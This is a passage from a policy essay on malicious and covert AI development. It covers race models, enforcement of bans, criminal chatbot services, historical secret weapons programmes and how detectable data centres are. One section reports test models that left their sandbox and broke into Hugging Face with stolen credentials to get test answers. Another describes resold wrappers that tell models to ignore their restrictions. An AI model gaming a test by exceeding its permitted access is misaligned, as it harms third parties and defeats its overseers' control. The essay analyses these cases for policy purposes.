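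Bostrom argues that the danger comes from the technology combined with the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which governments cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing a crime, no world authority can make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. He discusses restricting technology and reducing the number of people with destructive motives, but puts more weight on preventive policing and global governance. In the calculation, these measures would lower the number of developers, the chance that each is malicious, or the chance that a malicious one escapes notice.

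Bostrom does not claim to have proved that such a technology exists, and AI might not be one. A gang with a retrained model can do serious harm without threatening civilisation. The argument would apply fully to AI only if a small group could cause a catastrophe that defenders, who also have AI, could not prevent. In its extreme form, preventive policing means watching everyone all the time, and Bostrom accepts that a tyrant could misuse such a system. Since states and their leaders are among the possible malicious developers, giving them this power could increase the danger from them while reducing the danger from small groups.

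The calculation assumes that each developer turns malicious independently, which is unrealistic. Several may turn malicious for the same reason, such as a war, an extremist movement or the release of one dangerous model. In the extreme case, either all 500 turn malicious or none does. The chance of any malice is then still only 1%, but the damage would be enormous. For the same average risk, correlation therefore makes malice less frequent but more concentrated.

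People also choose to become developers. If 400 honest start-ups enter the market, the number of apocalyptic sects does not rise. But if someone publishes a powerful model that is cheap to alter, the existing sects may all become developers at once. The calculation is therefore a poor argument for limiting the number of companies, but a better one for worrying about how many people can obtain and alter a dangerous system.

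### Races between developers who mean no harm

Competition can lead developers to take risks that none of them wants. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care, from 0 to 1, is the probability that no disaster follows.

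In a race between two teams that know each other's skill, the leader can take only so much care before the other team would gain by taking less and winning. Suppose the leader's advantage in skill is 0.2 and the other team regards losing as no better than a disaster. If the leader chose a care level of 0.5, the rival could win with any level below 0.3, and it would prefer a 30% chance of a good outcome to none. To prevent this, the leader must lower its care to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the rival regarded the leader's safe victory as half as good as its own, the leader could raise its care to 0.4.

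Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that more teams and more hostility between them can each increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. On this model, a law that made every company publish its progress might encourage racing, although a confidential report to a regulator need not. But the model includes no regulator and no way for teams to punish one another for carelessness, so it shows why a rule might be needed but doesn't test whether one would work.

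The computer scientist The Anh Han and his colleagues have added rules to a different model of the race. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers either always follow safety precautions or always ignore them. Those who ignore them move faster but risk a disaster, and in each round they have some chance of being found out and earning nothing for that round. Strategies that earn more spread gradually through the population, without developers calculating which is best.

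A simplified calculation shows how self-interest and the common interest can diverge. Suppose a team that ignores precautions can finish three races in the time a careful team needs for two, but each careless win carries a 50% risk of losing the prize in a disaster. Two careful teams share the prizes equally, so each earns 0.5 of a prize in the time one careful race takes. Two careless teams earn 0.375 each in that time, so both would do better if both were careful. But a team that is as likely to meet a careless rival as a careful one can expect 0.25 if it is careful and about 0.56 if it isn't, so carelessness spreads.

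With these numbers, each team's interests conflict with the group's when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, teams take precautions in their own interest, and below it even the group does better by going fast. These figures cover only the developers' own gains and losses, not the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarises the effects of punishing unsafe behaviour in such models. Punishing it in every case reduces it where there is a conflict, but also discourages useful innovation where the risk is low.

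Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose letting developers choose whether to enter an agreement to act safely, and punishing only those who enter it and then break it. Other developers or an institution would impose the penalties. In the model, this greatly reduces unsafe behaviour where there is a conflict, without slowing innovation elsewhere. The paper only partly supports the White House and Seoul pledges of 2023 and 2024, because they had no such penalties.

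The race models also leave out malicious developers. In them, every team wants a working system and regards a disaster as a loss, but a malicious developer may want the disaster. The models are still indirectly relevant, because a company in a hurry may neglect the security of its model weights or release a model without enough testing. Either mistake could give a model to a malicious developer who could never have won the race.

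### Do rules restrain only the law-abiding?

A common objection to rules that are hard to enforce is that they will restrain honest people but not dangerous ones. In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor McGinnis (2010) applies this argument mostly to states. He was answering the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had called for people to give up technologies that could lead to AI as capable as humans. McGinnis argues that a country gains too much military advantage from AI to give it up, and that inspectors could not verify a worldwide ban. A bomb programme needs substantial infrastructure, whereas "Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage." If the United States stopped, he argues, less scrupulous states would have even more reason to continue. He would rather have the government fund research into AI that does not endanger people.

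McGinnis also considers Joy's proposal that scientists swear an oath not to do dangerous research. He thinks many would refuse, and that governments and private companies would give the others reasons to break it. Even those who wanted to keep it could hardly predict which discoveries would lead to dangerous AI. This is a reasonable criticism of guidelines in general, since they also depend on people who agree with them and know how to apply them.

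A developer working in a garage is now a less convincing example for the largest models, which are trained in large data centres, but it is still realistic for altering an open-weight model and for some basic research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed less computing power than eight advanced AI chips provide to find about half of the new methods behind two well-known models. Scher calls an operation of that size effectively undetectable. McGinnis was therefore right that some work would escape a ban.

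His argument also depends on the rule being a ban. If honest developers stop and dishonest ones continue, the dishonest ones may take the lead. A duty to report a training run or guard model weights has a smaller effect, because honest developers can comply and keep working, with some loss of time and money. The objection is strongest against a ban that binds only some states, and much weaker against the laws now in force in Europe and California.

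Even a ban that malicious developers ignore can make their work harder, because they rarely work alone. They may need people who sell chips, rent out computers, lend money or write code, and most of these people have less to gain from the project than its leader does. If a supplier would earn 1 by helping undetected and lose 50 if detected, any chance of detection above 1/51, or about 2%, is enough to deter him. Deterring the leader might take a chance of 90% or more, but a much lower chance can still deprive him of help.

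Helpers can also report the project, and a report becomes more likely as their number grows. If twenty people know the project's purpose and each independently has a 5% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is 64%. But a sect chooses members for their loyalty, and a state can threaten their families, so the true chance may be much lower. A person who alters a downloaded model alone at home has no helpers who could be deterred or could report them.

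A ban, like a duty to register, lets police act before anyone is harmed, without first proving what the builder meant to do. Scher points out that research is difficult and that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so a search may well find evidence. Police still need a reason to suspect someone, and a broad offence would let them search people who are doing nothing dangerous.

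Finally, a ban can reduce the total effort that goes into the banned research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has proposed an international halt to the development of AI more capable than humans. He considers what would happen if such an agreement made specified kinds of research a crime. Many people and companies would obey, partly to avoid the consequences of getting caught. The work would also acquire a stigma, and investors would withdraw. He informally estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is. The estimate is for a worldwide criminal ban, so it cannot be used to predict the effect of a reporting duty or a pledge.

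The estimate also measures total effort rather than malicious effort. Suppose that five of 500 projects are malicious and that a ban leaves 50 projects running, including all five. There are still five malicious projects, but their share has risen from 1% to 10%. Investigators would still benefit, because they would have fewer projects to examine and each would be ten times as likely to be malicious. The remaining projects would also have fewer published discoveries to use and fewer legal companies to hide among. But the ban would have stopped 450 non-malicious projects, which is hard to justify unless the danger is very great.

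These replies could weaken as AI improves. Scher expects AI systems to do much, and perhaps all, of the research by the time any agreement takes effect. A project might then need computing power but hardly any human experts, so there would be fewer people for the law to deter and fewer who might report the project. The law could still apply to whoever sold or rented out the chips.

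## Recorded cases of malicious builders and secret programmes

In 2016, Pistono and Yampolskiy listed the people who might build a malevolent AI, but they had no recorded attempts to examine. Researchers now have some, mostly chatbots that criminals sell for fraud and hacking. The sellers advertise to strangers, so a researcher can buy the product and try to work out where the model came from. No comparable public evidence exists on covert AI projects run by states. The closest parallels are secret projects in biology, nuclear physics, chemistry and medicine.

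### Chatbots sold to criminals

A criminal who wants to sell a chatbot can train a model from scratch, which takes the most money and skill, or alter an open-weight model. The easiest way is usually to buy or steal access to a company's model and resell it through a "wrapper", a program that forwards customers' requests along with instructions to ignore the company's restrictions. Such a reseller is a malicious user rather than a malicious developer, because they don't change the model.

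*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this trade. The researchers collected 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Only 25 of the listings advertised services built on language models, and these covered 14 services. They also searched two ordinary websites where anyone can set up a chatbot, and found 198 chatbots that would produce malicious code, phishing emails or scam web pages on request.

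Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free samples and seven by purchase, and identified the model behind seven of them. Six ran on OpenAI's commercial models. The seventh ran on an altered version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 that someone else had already published. Of the 198 chatbots on ordinary websites, 196 used commercial models from OpenAI or Anthropic and two used an altered version of an earlier Llama. None of the models they identified had been trained from scratch by a criminal.

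The 198 chatbots are weak evidence on this point, because the two websites supply ready-made models, and a person who had trained a model for crime would have little reason to put it there. The paid services are better evidence, but there are only seven of them. For three of the seven, Lin and colleagues used a program that compared the service's answers with those of six known models and picked the closest. It was right about 87% of the time in tests, but it could only pick one of the six, so it would have misidentified a home-made model. Its results agreed with the sellers' statements and the network traffic.

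The researchers never obtained the other five services, which included the two best known, WormGPT and FraudGPT. They paid for both and for a third but received nothing, and other buyers complained of the same thing. Two cryptocurrency addresses belonging to WormGPT received 84 payments worth $28,325 in less than two months of 2023, which is good evidence of demand, though some of the money may have come from people who were cheated. According to Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged* (2025), the original WormGPT used GPT-J, an open model, so even the most famous of these services was apparently not trained from scratch.

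Most subscriptions cost between $65 and $199 a month, and the products were often poor. Lin and colleagues asked the nine services for programs to exploit two known software flaws, and none of the 50 programs they received worked. In a separate test, people recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of older phishing emails written without AI. These results come from 2023 models, so they are a poor guide to what a criminal could buy in 2026.

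In January 2024 OpenAI withdrew two old models, and three of the services stopped working. OpenAI did not need to know who the sellers were to do this. The service that used the altered Llama was still running in March. The two websites could also shut down the chatbots they hosted, but they used this power less. Several months after Lin and colleagues reported their findings to both sites, 70% of the malicious chatbots on one and 86% on the other were still available.

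### Where the models of 2025 and 2026 came from

Later evidence comes mainly from security companies, which sell protection against the threats they describe and seldom publish enough data for others to repeat their work. Most of them nevertheless play down the threat of criminals building their own models. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) concludes that most criminal AI services do not appear to use models that criminals built themselves, and describes many of the brands as short-lived names for repackaged public models.

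The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that criminals "struggle to develop custom models". Its main example is Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a custom AI running on their own machines. Google's investigators found that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini, and closed the accounts involved. Google was well placed to discover this because the sellers were its customers, but it would have seen much less of a criminal who ran a model on their own machines.

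Other reports describe resold access. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* covers a tool from early 2025 that appeared to be a wrapper around xAI's Grok. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes sellers offering access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, although Sophos did not check most of the claims it collected. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers now look for anonymous access to the best commercial models, which suggests they still prefer these to anything they could build themselves.

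Altered open-weight models appear more often than they did in 2023. Cato Networks, a security company, investigated a service called Nytheon AI and traced each of its models to a legitimate open one from Meta, Google, Alibaba or the American company Reka AI. SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models* notes that one of Nytheon's models was a version that a hobbyist had altered for writing fiction. The person who sold that model to criminals was therefore not the person who had removed its restrictions, and probably only the seller meant any harm.

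The Russian security company BI.ZONE read more than 7,400 messages about AI on criminal forums. According to CNews' *Теневой ИИ* (2026), about 30% of the "uncensored" models discussed there were public models with preset instructions, and about 70% were altered open-source models. Prices ran from $6 to $990 a month. BI.ZONE tested the most popular ones and found that none could produce a ready-to-use attack tool. It also found sellers advertising for specialists who could retrain a model for attacks. These advertisements come closest, among the reports, to malicious development in the strict sense, because the sellers wanted to change a model's capabilities and not only which requests it refused.

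Positive Technologies, another Russian security company, and researchers at ITMO University studied the leaked source code of a service operating under the WormGPT name. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* reports that the service used an open model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to act as an AI without limits. The model summarised public articles about security, and the advertised advanced functions did not exist. About 200 of more than 4,000 registered users had paid, according to Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026).

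Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025), which relays the findings of the security company Resecurity, describes "dark" language models as either built from scratch or modified from legitimate ones, but gives no example of one built from scratch. The service it covers took three to five minutes to complete some tasks, which Resecurity attributed to limited computing power. If so, its operator is unlikely to have had enough computing power to train a good model.

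The table sets out what researchers have found on each origin and which rule might work against it.

| Origin of the model | Evidence from 2023 | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Rule that could make a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch by criminals | None of the seven paid services that Lin and colleagues traced | Claimed by Help Net Security without an example | Duties on whoever sells or rents out large amounts of computing power |
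| Open-weight model, altered or with new instructions | One of seven | Nytheon AI; the leaked WormGPT service; about 70% of the "uncensored" models in BI.ZONE's sample | Duties on the original developer before release; a criminal offence of making or supplying tools for crime |
| Resold access to a commercial model | Six of seven | Xanthorox; the tool that used Grok | Duties on AI companies to check customers and close accounts |

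The two periods do not show a reliable trend, since Lin and colleagues traced services they had bought, while BI.ZONE classified models that people discussed on forums. A move towards open models would still make sense, because a seller who depends on a company's service can lose the whole business if the company closes an account or retires a model.

A requirement to report large training runs would not have exposed any of the sellers in these studies, because most of them trained no models and the rest modified models that others had trained. Rules for commercial AI companies are more promising, but they will lead some criminals to switch to open-weight models, which those companies do not control.

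Kommersant also reports an estimate by Positive Technologies and ITMO that open-weight models match closed ones on hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months. If that is right, a company that keeps criminals from using its best model delays them by roughly a year at most, unless the makers of open models also hold back dangerous versions. That delay can still help if defenders use it to find and fix security flaws first.

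The harm these services do is much harder to measure. CNews' *Red Security* (2026) describes a study of more than 700,000 advertisements on criminal forums, in which packaged AI services made up 34% of the posts about attacks and fraud with AI. The number of such advertisements had tripled in a year. But advertisements only show what sellers hope to sell, and the leaked WormGPT code shows that the product can be very different. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the report says it is difficult to confirm whether AI has increased the number of real attacks. The report identifies a similar gap in the evidence on biological and chemical weapons, where thorough studies are rare and experts still disagree about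 whether AI mainly helps people who already have the skills or also enables novices.

### Harm without malice at Hugging Face

Positive Technologies and ITMO also collected 55 documented uses of AI in cyberattacks. A model acted on its own or nearly so in only five of them, and Kommersant notes that these included lawful research and tests in which models broke out of an isolated environment and into real systems. Some of the most capable attacks on record therefore came from developers who had not meant to attack anyone.

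The best-documented example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI (2026) explains that the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get them. Hugging Face's security team detected and contained the intrusion, and in mid-July publicly attributed it to an AI agent. On 21 July, about a week after the attack, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own.

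OpenAI's staff had noticed strange activity on their own systems but did not at first connect it with the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that they made the connection when they asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that it had already done so. Attribution came quickly partly because OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which a malicious developer would not have done.

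Hugging Face's staff could see what the intruder did, but its purpose was harder to establish. One of them, Adrien Carreira, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was cautiously mapping out what it could do. This reading was fair and matched OpenAI's explanation, but a spy or a patient thief would also explore cautiously and avoid breaking things. OpenAI held the evidence that distinguished an accident from an attack: the test the models had been given, their instructions, and the records of what they did before they escaped.

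Outsiders saw only part of that evidence. OpenAI asked METR and another research firm, Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The misbehaviour had begun two months earlier, and OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that it missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). For most of that period, the public depends on OpenAI's account. Nothing in the record suggests malice, and OpenAI had little to gain from stealing the answers to its own test. But a company that had attacked someone on purpose could offer a very similar explanation.

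In a case like this, prosecutors could hardly prove intent without the developer's records. A duty to contain dangerous tests, keep records and report incidents does not depend on intent, so it can be enforced without that proof. It also makes it riskier for a developer to falsely claim an accident, because investigators can check the claim against the required records.

### Two state programmes under treaties

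The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It is binding but has no inspectors. A government that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government helped to negotiate the treaty but was expanding its own biological weapons programme when the treaty took effect.

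Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that the government presented as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The cover was partly true, because some of its sites also made medicines and vaccines. Managers told most employees only what they needed to know for their jobs. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

The first strong hint of the Soviet programme came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, provided the decisive evidence when he defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme.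 President Yeltsin acknowledged its existence in 1992.

Pasechnik's defection allows a rough estimate of how rarely insiders may talk. If the programme employed an average of 20,000 people from 1975 to 1989, they worked about 280,000 person-years before a senior scientist gave the West a full account. At that rate, twenty people could keep a secret for thousands of years. This exaggerates how well secrets keep, because most employees knew too little to give anything away and could not easily leave the country. Staff at a private company in a democracy risk much less by speaking. Still, the Soviet case shows that a large project does not always leak quickly when a state controls the people in it.

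The exposure of the Soviet biological weapons programme did not lead to a strong new rule. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visits at one another's biological sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years. Separate negotiations on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss violations and might expose defence work and trade secrets. Both objections would apply at least as strongly to inspections of AI companies.

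During the 1980s Iraq built up a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb while it was under international nuclear inspection. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and had agreed to declare all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In practice the agency's inspectors visited the places where Iraq had declared such material and checked that none was missing. Iraq ran the secret programme at undeclared sites and in other buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre that the inspectors regularly visited. They could confirm that the declared fuel was in place without learning about the secret work in nearby buildings.

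Iraq bought much of its equipment from Western companies. Many of the items had ordinary industrial uses, so a supplier could sell them lawfully, or at least without asking many questions. Suppliers can expose a project only if someone has told them what to look for, or if an authority collects records of their separate sales and sees the pattern.

The programme was discovered because Iraq's defeat in war in 1991 led the Security Council to give inspectors far wider powers than the treaty had. Satellite pictures and Iraqi informants helped them learn where to look. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed lorries carrying away enrichment equipment. In September, inspectors found documents on the design of a weapon.

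Governments changed the nuclear rules more successfully than the biological ones. In 1992 the main exporting countries agreed to control exports of equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses. In 1997 the IAEA approved the Model Additional Protocol, which binds only states that accept it. Those states must declare far more, including related research and the manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors may visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples that can reveal undeclared work. The protocol addresses the failure at Tuwaitha because inspectors must now check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. AI inspectors who visited only declared data centres would repeat that failure.

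### A sect and a scientist

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese sect whose leader predicted an apocalypse. It had wealthy members, several trained scientists and enough money to build a chemical plant in the countryside near Mount Fuji. Preparing for murder was a crime in Japan, but no Japanese law specifically banned private individuals from making nerve gas. Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, but the treaty did not take effect until 1997.

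The sect bought chemicals through companies it controlled. It had been a registered religious organisation since 1989, and the police were reluctant to seem to be persecuting a religion. Its legal status gave it some of the protection that Pistono and Yampolskiy expected a malevolent AI group to get from trade secrecy.

Several signs preceded Aum's best-known attack. In June 1994 its members released the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people, and an eighth died years later. The police at first suspected a local man whose family had been poisoned. In July people living near the sect's plant complained of fumes. Later that year police scientists found traces of sarin production in the soil there, and a national newspaper reported the discovery on 1 January 1995.

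By March the police were preparing a large raid, after members of the sect kidnapped a man in Tokyo. Aum's leaders expected the raid and attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The police entered the sect's buildings two days later. They had detected the project early enough to prevent the attack but acted too late, and the prospect of a raid seems to have hastened the attack. Early detection therefore helps little unless the authorities have the legal power and the confidence to act on it at once.

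The Japanese parliament passed new laws within weeks, including one that made it a crime to produce or possess sarin and similar substances, so the police no longer had to connect a laboratory with a planned murder. A 1999 law allowed the authorities to watch and inspect only groups that had already committed mass murder, so it could not have helped against Aum before its first killings.

In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered when they were embryos. He meant no harm and wanted to create children who would be resistant to HIV, so his case is closer to that of an ambitious and careless AI developer than a malicious one. It is relevant because he faced rules that resembled guidelines and went to some trouble to get round them.

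Since 2003, Chinese ministries had told researchers not to implant embryos used in research and fertility clinics not to alter embryos' genes for reproduction, but their rules set no criminal penalty for doing so. A Chinese court later found that He Jiankui and two colleagues had forged an ethics approval and arranged for other people to take blood tests in place of volunteers with HIV, whom the rules excluded from fertility treatment. The review system depended on the documents being genuine. The ethics committees that now examine some Chinese AI research will have the same weakness unless someone checks the documents independently.

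Several foreign scientists knew about the project, and some advised He against it, but none made it public. In November 2018, shortly before He was due to speak at a conference in Hong Kong, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* found an entry for it in a Chinese register of clinical trials. The twins had already been born. He had posted the entry himself and prepared videos to announce his success because he wanted recognition, and a person who builds something to harm others has no such reason to register it.

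The court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, an offence that did not mention gene editing. Legislators then turned a guideline he had ignored into a binding rule. From March 2021 a new article of the Criminal Law made it a specific offence to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases.

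### Projects that nobody found

These records contain only projects that someone discovered, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose there are 100 secret projects, half run carelessly and half carefully, and investigators discover 80% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones. The record will then contain 40 careless projects and five careful ones. A historian who relied on it would conclude that nearly nine in ten secret projects are careless, when only half are. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, because finding them would require counting the projects that stayed hidden.

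The same bias affects the evidence on criminal AI. The sellers of WormGPT had to advertise to earn anything, and researchers found them through their advertisements. A gang that altered a model for its own use would not post a listing, and a competent gang has the least need to sell a service to beginners. Lin and colleagues' sample and Google's therefore suggest that original models are rare among the services that criminals sell to one another, but do not show that no criminal has trained one.

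Secret programmes can also take years to discover. In 1985 the Soviet biological weapons programme was already enormous, but other countries only suspected that it existed. AI has been useful to criminals and armies for only a few years, so the absence of a known covert state project in 2026 is weak evidence that none exists.

Case records also cannot measure how well a rule deters people. A government that considered a weapons programme but dropped the idea for fear of inspectors would leave little evidence for historians, as would a programmer who decided against selling a criminal chatbot. Four famous violations make rules look weaker than they may be, because the people who obeyed are missing from the record too.

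The comparison with AI is also limited because weapons programmes and medical experiments had to produce something physical. Anthrax spores drifted over a city, Iraq's enrichment equipment filled a line of lorries, fumes and residues surrounded Aum's plant, and He Jiankui's experiment led to the birth of children. A person who retrains a small open-weight model produces only a file. The largest training runs are more like Iraq's programme because they need industrial sites. Alteration of an existing model would probably be harder to discover than the historical cases suggest.

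## Measurements of how visible an AI project is

The size of an AI project largely determines how hard it is to discover. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the lawyer Scherer argued that AI would be harder to regulate than most dangerous technologies of the twentieth century. Building a chemical works or a nuclear plant required a large site, expensive equipment and on-site staff, so regulators could easily learn who was responsible and where. Scherer argued that AI developers could work far apart and with little visible infrastructure. They could also combine parts that strangers had made at different times, and outsiders might not be able to tell how the result worked.

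Scherer's example of diffuse work was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. By April 2015 it had received more than 18,000 changes from its users, some of whom did not state where they lived. But he thought that if computing power proved crucial, governments and large corporations might be the only organisations able to build strong AI for many years, and regulators could readily identify them. Later measurements support this exception for the largest training runs and his original claim for most other work.

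### The largest data centres

At the end of November 2026, the largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Its computing hardware can draw about 1,246 megawatts (MW) and has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a common unit. Epoch AI calculates that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

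A very large AI data centre would be hard to build in secret. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at $32 billion, and notes that about 3,000 people were working there in July 2025. A large workforce does not guarantee exposure, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed, but cooling equipment is harder to hide. One rack of modern AI chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack, so operators need rows of large cooling units outside the building, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch therefore considers the common comparison with the secret Manhattan Project a somewhat poor one.

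The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes two cases in which satellite images contradicted a company's account or its permits. In one, the construction company Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates were complete. A satellite image from 3 April showed bare ground where part of the foundations should have been, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have used the words loosely, but an outsider who relied on the announcement would have badly misjudged the project's progress.

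The second case concerned xAI's first Colossus site, also in Memphis. According to the Federation, the company had permits for 15 gas turbines, but photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 in April 2025. After residents complained, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines, and an image from October showed 12. This is good evidence that outsiders can enforce a rule about visible equipment. But the outsiders here knew where to look and had a permit to compare with the photographs, and they would have neither advantage with a covert project.

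The Federation considers satellite images much better for tracking construction at a known site than for finding an unknown one, because a data centre can look like a warehouse. Its study mainly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings in cities.

### Error margins and missing sites

Epoch usually learns of a data centre from news reports, company announcements or existing databases, and then studies images, permits and company documents. It sometimes finds sites by accident. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Epoch has also analysed Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the site's computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. Foreign observers can therefore learn something about large sites in countries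 that publish little.

Even so, Epoch estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States. An intelligence agency has better cameras than a small public team, as well as informants and intercepted messages, so the figure has little bearing on how much a government would miss.

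For the sites it does cover, Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates of computing power supply to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, this gives a range of roughly 890 to 1,740 MW. Errors can be larger when analysts misidentify equipment. Epoch's researchers once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

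An accurate estimate of a data center's electricity use may still give a poor estimate of its computing power. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded new figures for Huawei's site at Wuhu. The power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW, but the estimate of computing power fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents because Epoch had revised its view of which chips were inside. A treaty that limited computing power would need better information than this about the chips at each site.

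Satellite images also don't show what the chips are doing, even in the biggest data centres, which are no longer inconspicuous. A site may serve millions of chatbot users, train one model or divide its capacity among several customers, and Epoch often cannot tell which AI company is renting it.

Electricity records could provide a second check. A one-gigawatt site would need about 3% of Britain's electricity, so the grid operator could hardly overlook it. In Memphis, the Federation's author compared two similar substations and inferred that the newer one could supply about 150 MW, which broadly matched the local utility's later announcement. But a national regulator does not automatically learn what a utility knows about its customers. *Information is Power* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that American energy analysts lack consumption data for individual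 data centres and asks Congress to have that data collected. The group mainly wants it for grid planning, but it could also help investigators notice an unexplained large customer.

### How large a site does a project need?

Companies build gigawatt sites because they want far more computing power than a training run at the legal thresholds requires. Suppose an H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and developers get 40% of that in practice. They would then need about 32,000 H100s to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations within 90 days. That is about 2% of the capacity of Colossus 2. This much computing power would draw about 45 MW with H100s, or about 27 MW with hardware as efficient as that of Colossus 2. A run large enough to trigger American reporting duties could therefore take place at a site smaller than those the Federation mainly studied.

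*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that the company trained this model, one of the best open ones of its time, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the total as 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that many chips. If each chip and its supporting equipment drew 1.4 kilowatts, the cluster used about 3 MW. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, which also exclude the experiments before the final run, but even ten times that power would be below 50 MW.

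The table compares these projects with the small-scale research discussed next. The power figures for the three smaller projects are rough calculations from the assumptions above.

| Work | Computing hardware | Power | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 at full capacity | 1.475 million H100 equivalents | 1,246 MW | Construction, turbines and cooling equipment |
| A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | 32,000 H100 equivalents | 27–45 MW | A large order for chips; perhaps unusual cooling equipment |
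| DeepSeek-V3's final training run | 2,048 H800s | 3 MW | A large rental or purchase of chips |
| Research on one of the cheaper new methods | Eight H100s or fewer | About 11 kilowatts | Very little |

### Research and alteration

The last row comes from the best available measurement of how much computing power AI research needs, Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). Barnett listed 36 innovations that developers had used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original publication to add up the operations in the experiments and calculate the capacity of the hardware. The transformer, the basic design of almost all current language models, came from experiments on a single machine with eight chips much weaker than H100s. Barnett found that a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

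Eight H100s use about as much electricity as an electric shower. Scher called an operation of this size effectively undetectable because he knew of no method that could reliably find every such machine in the world. He did not test any methods, so his claim has weaker support than a measurement would give it, but probably no one could pick out one such machine by its heat or electricity use.

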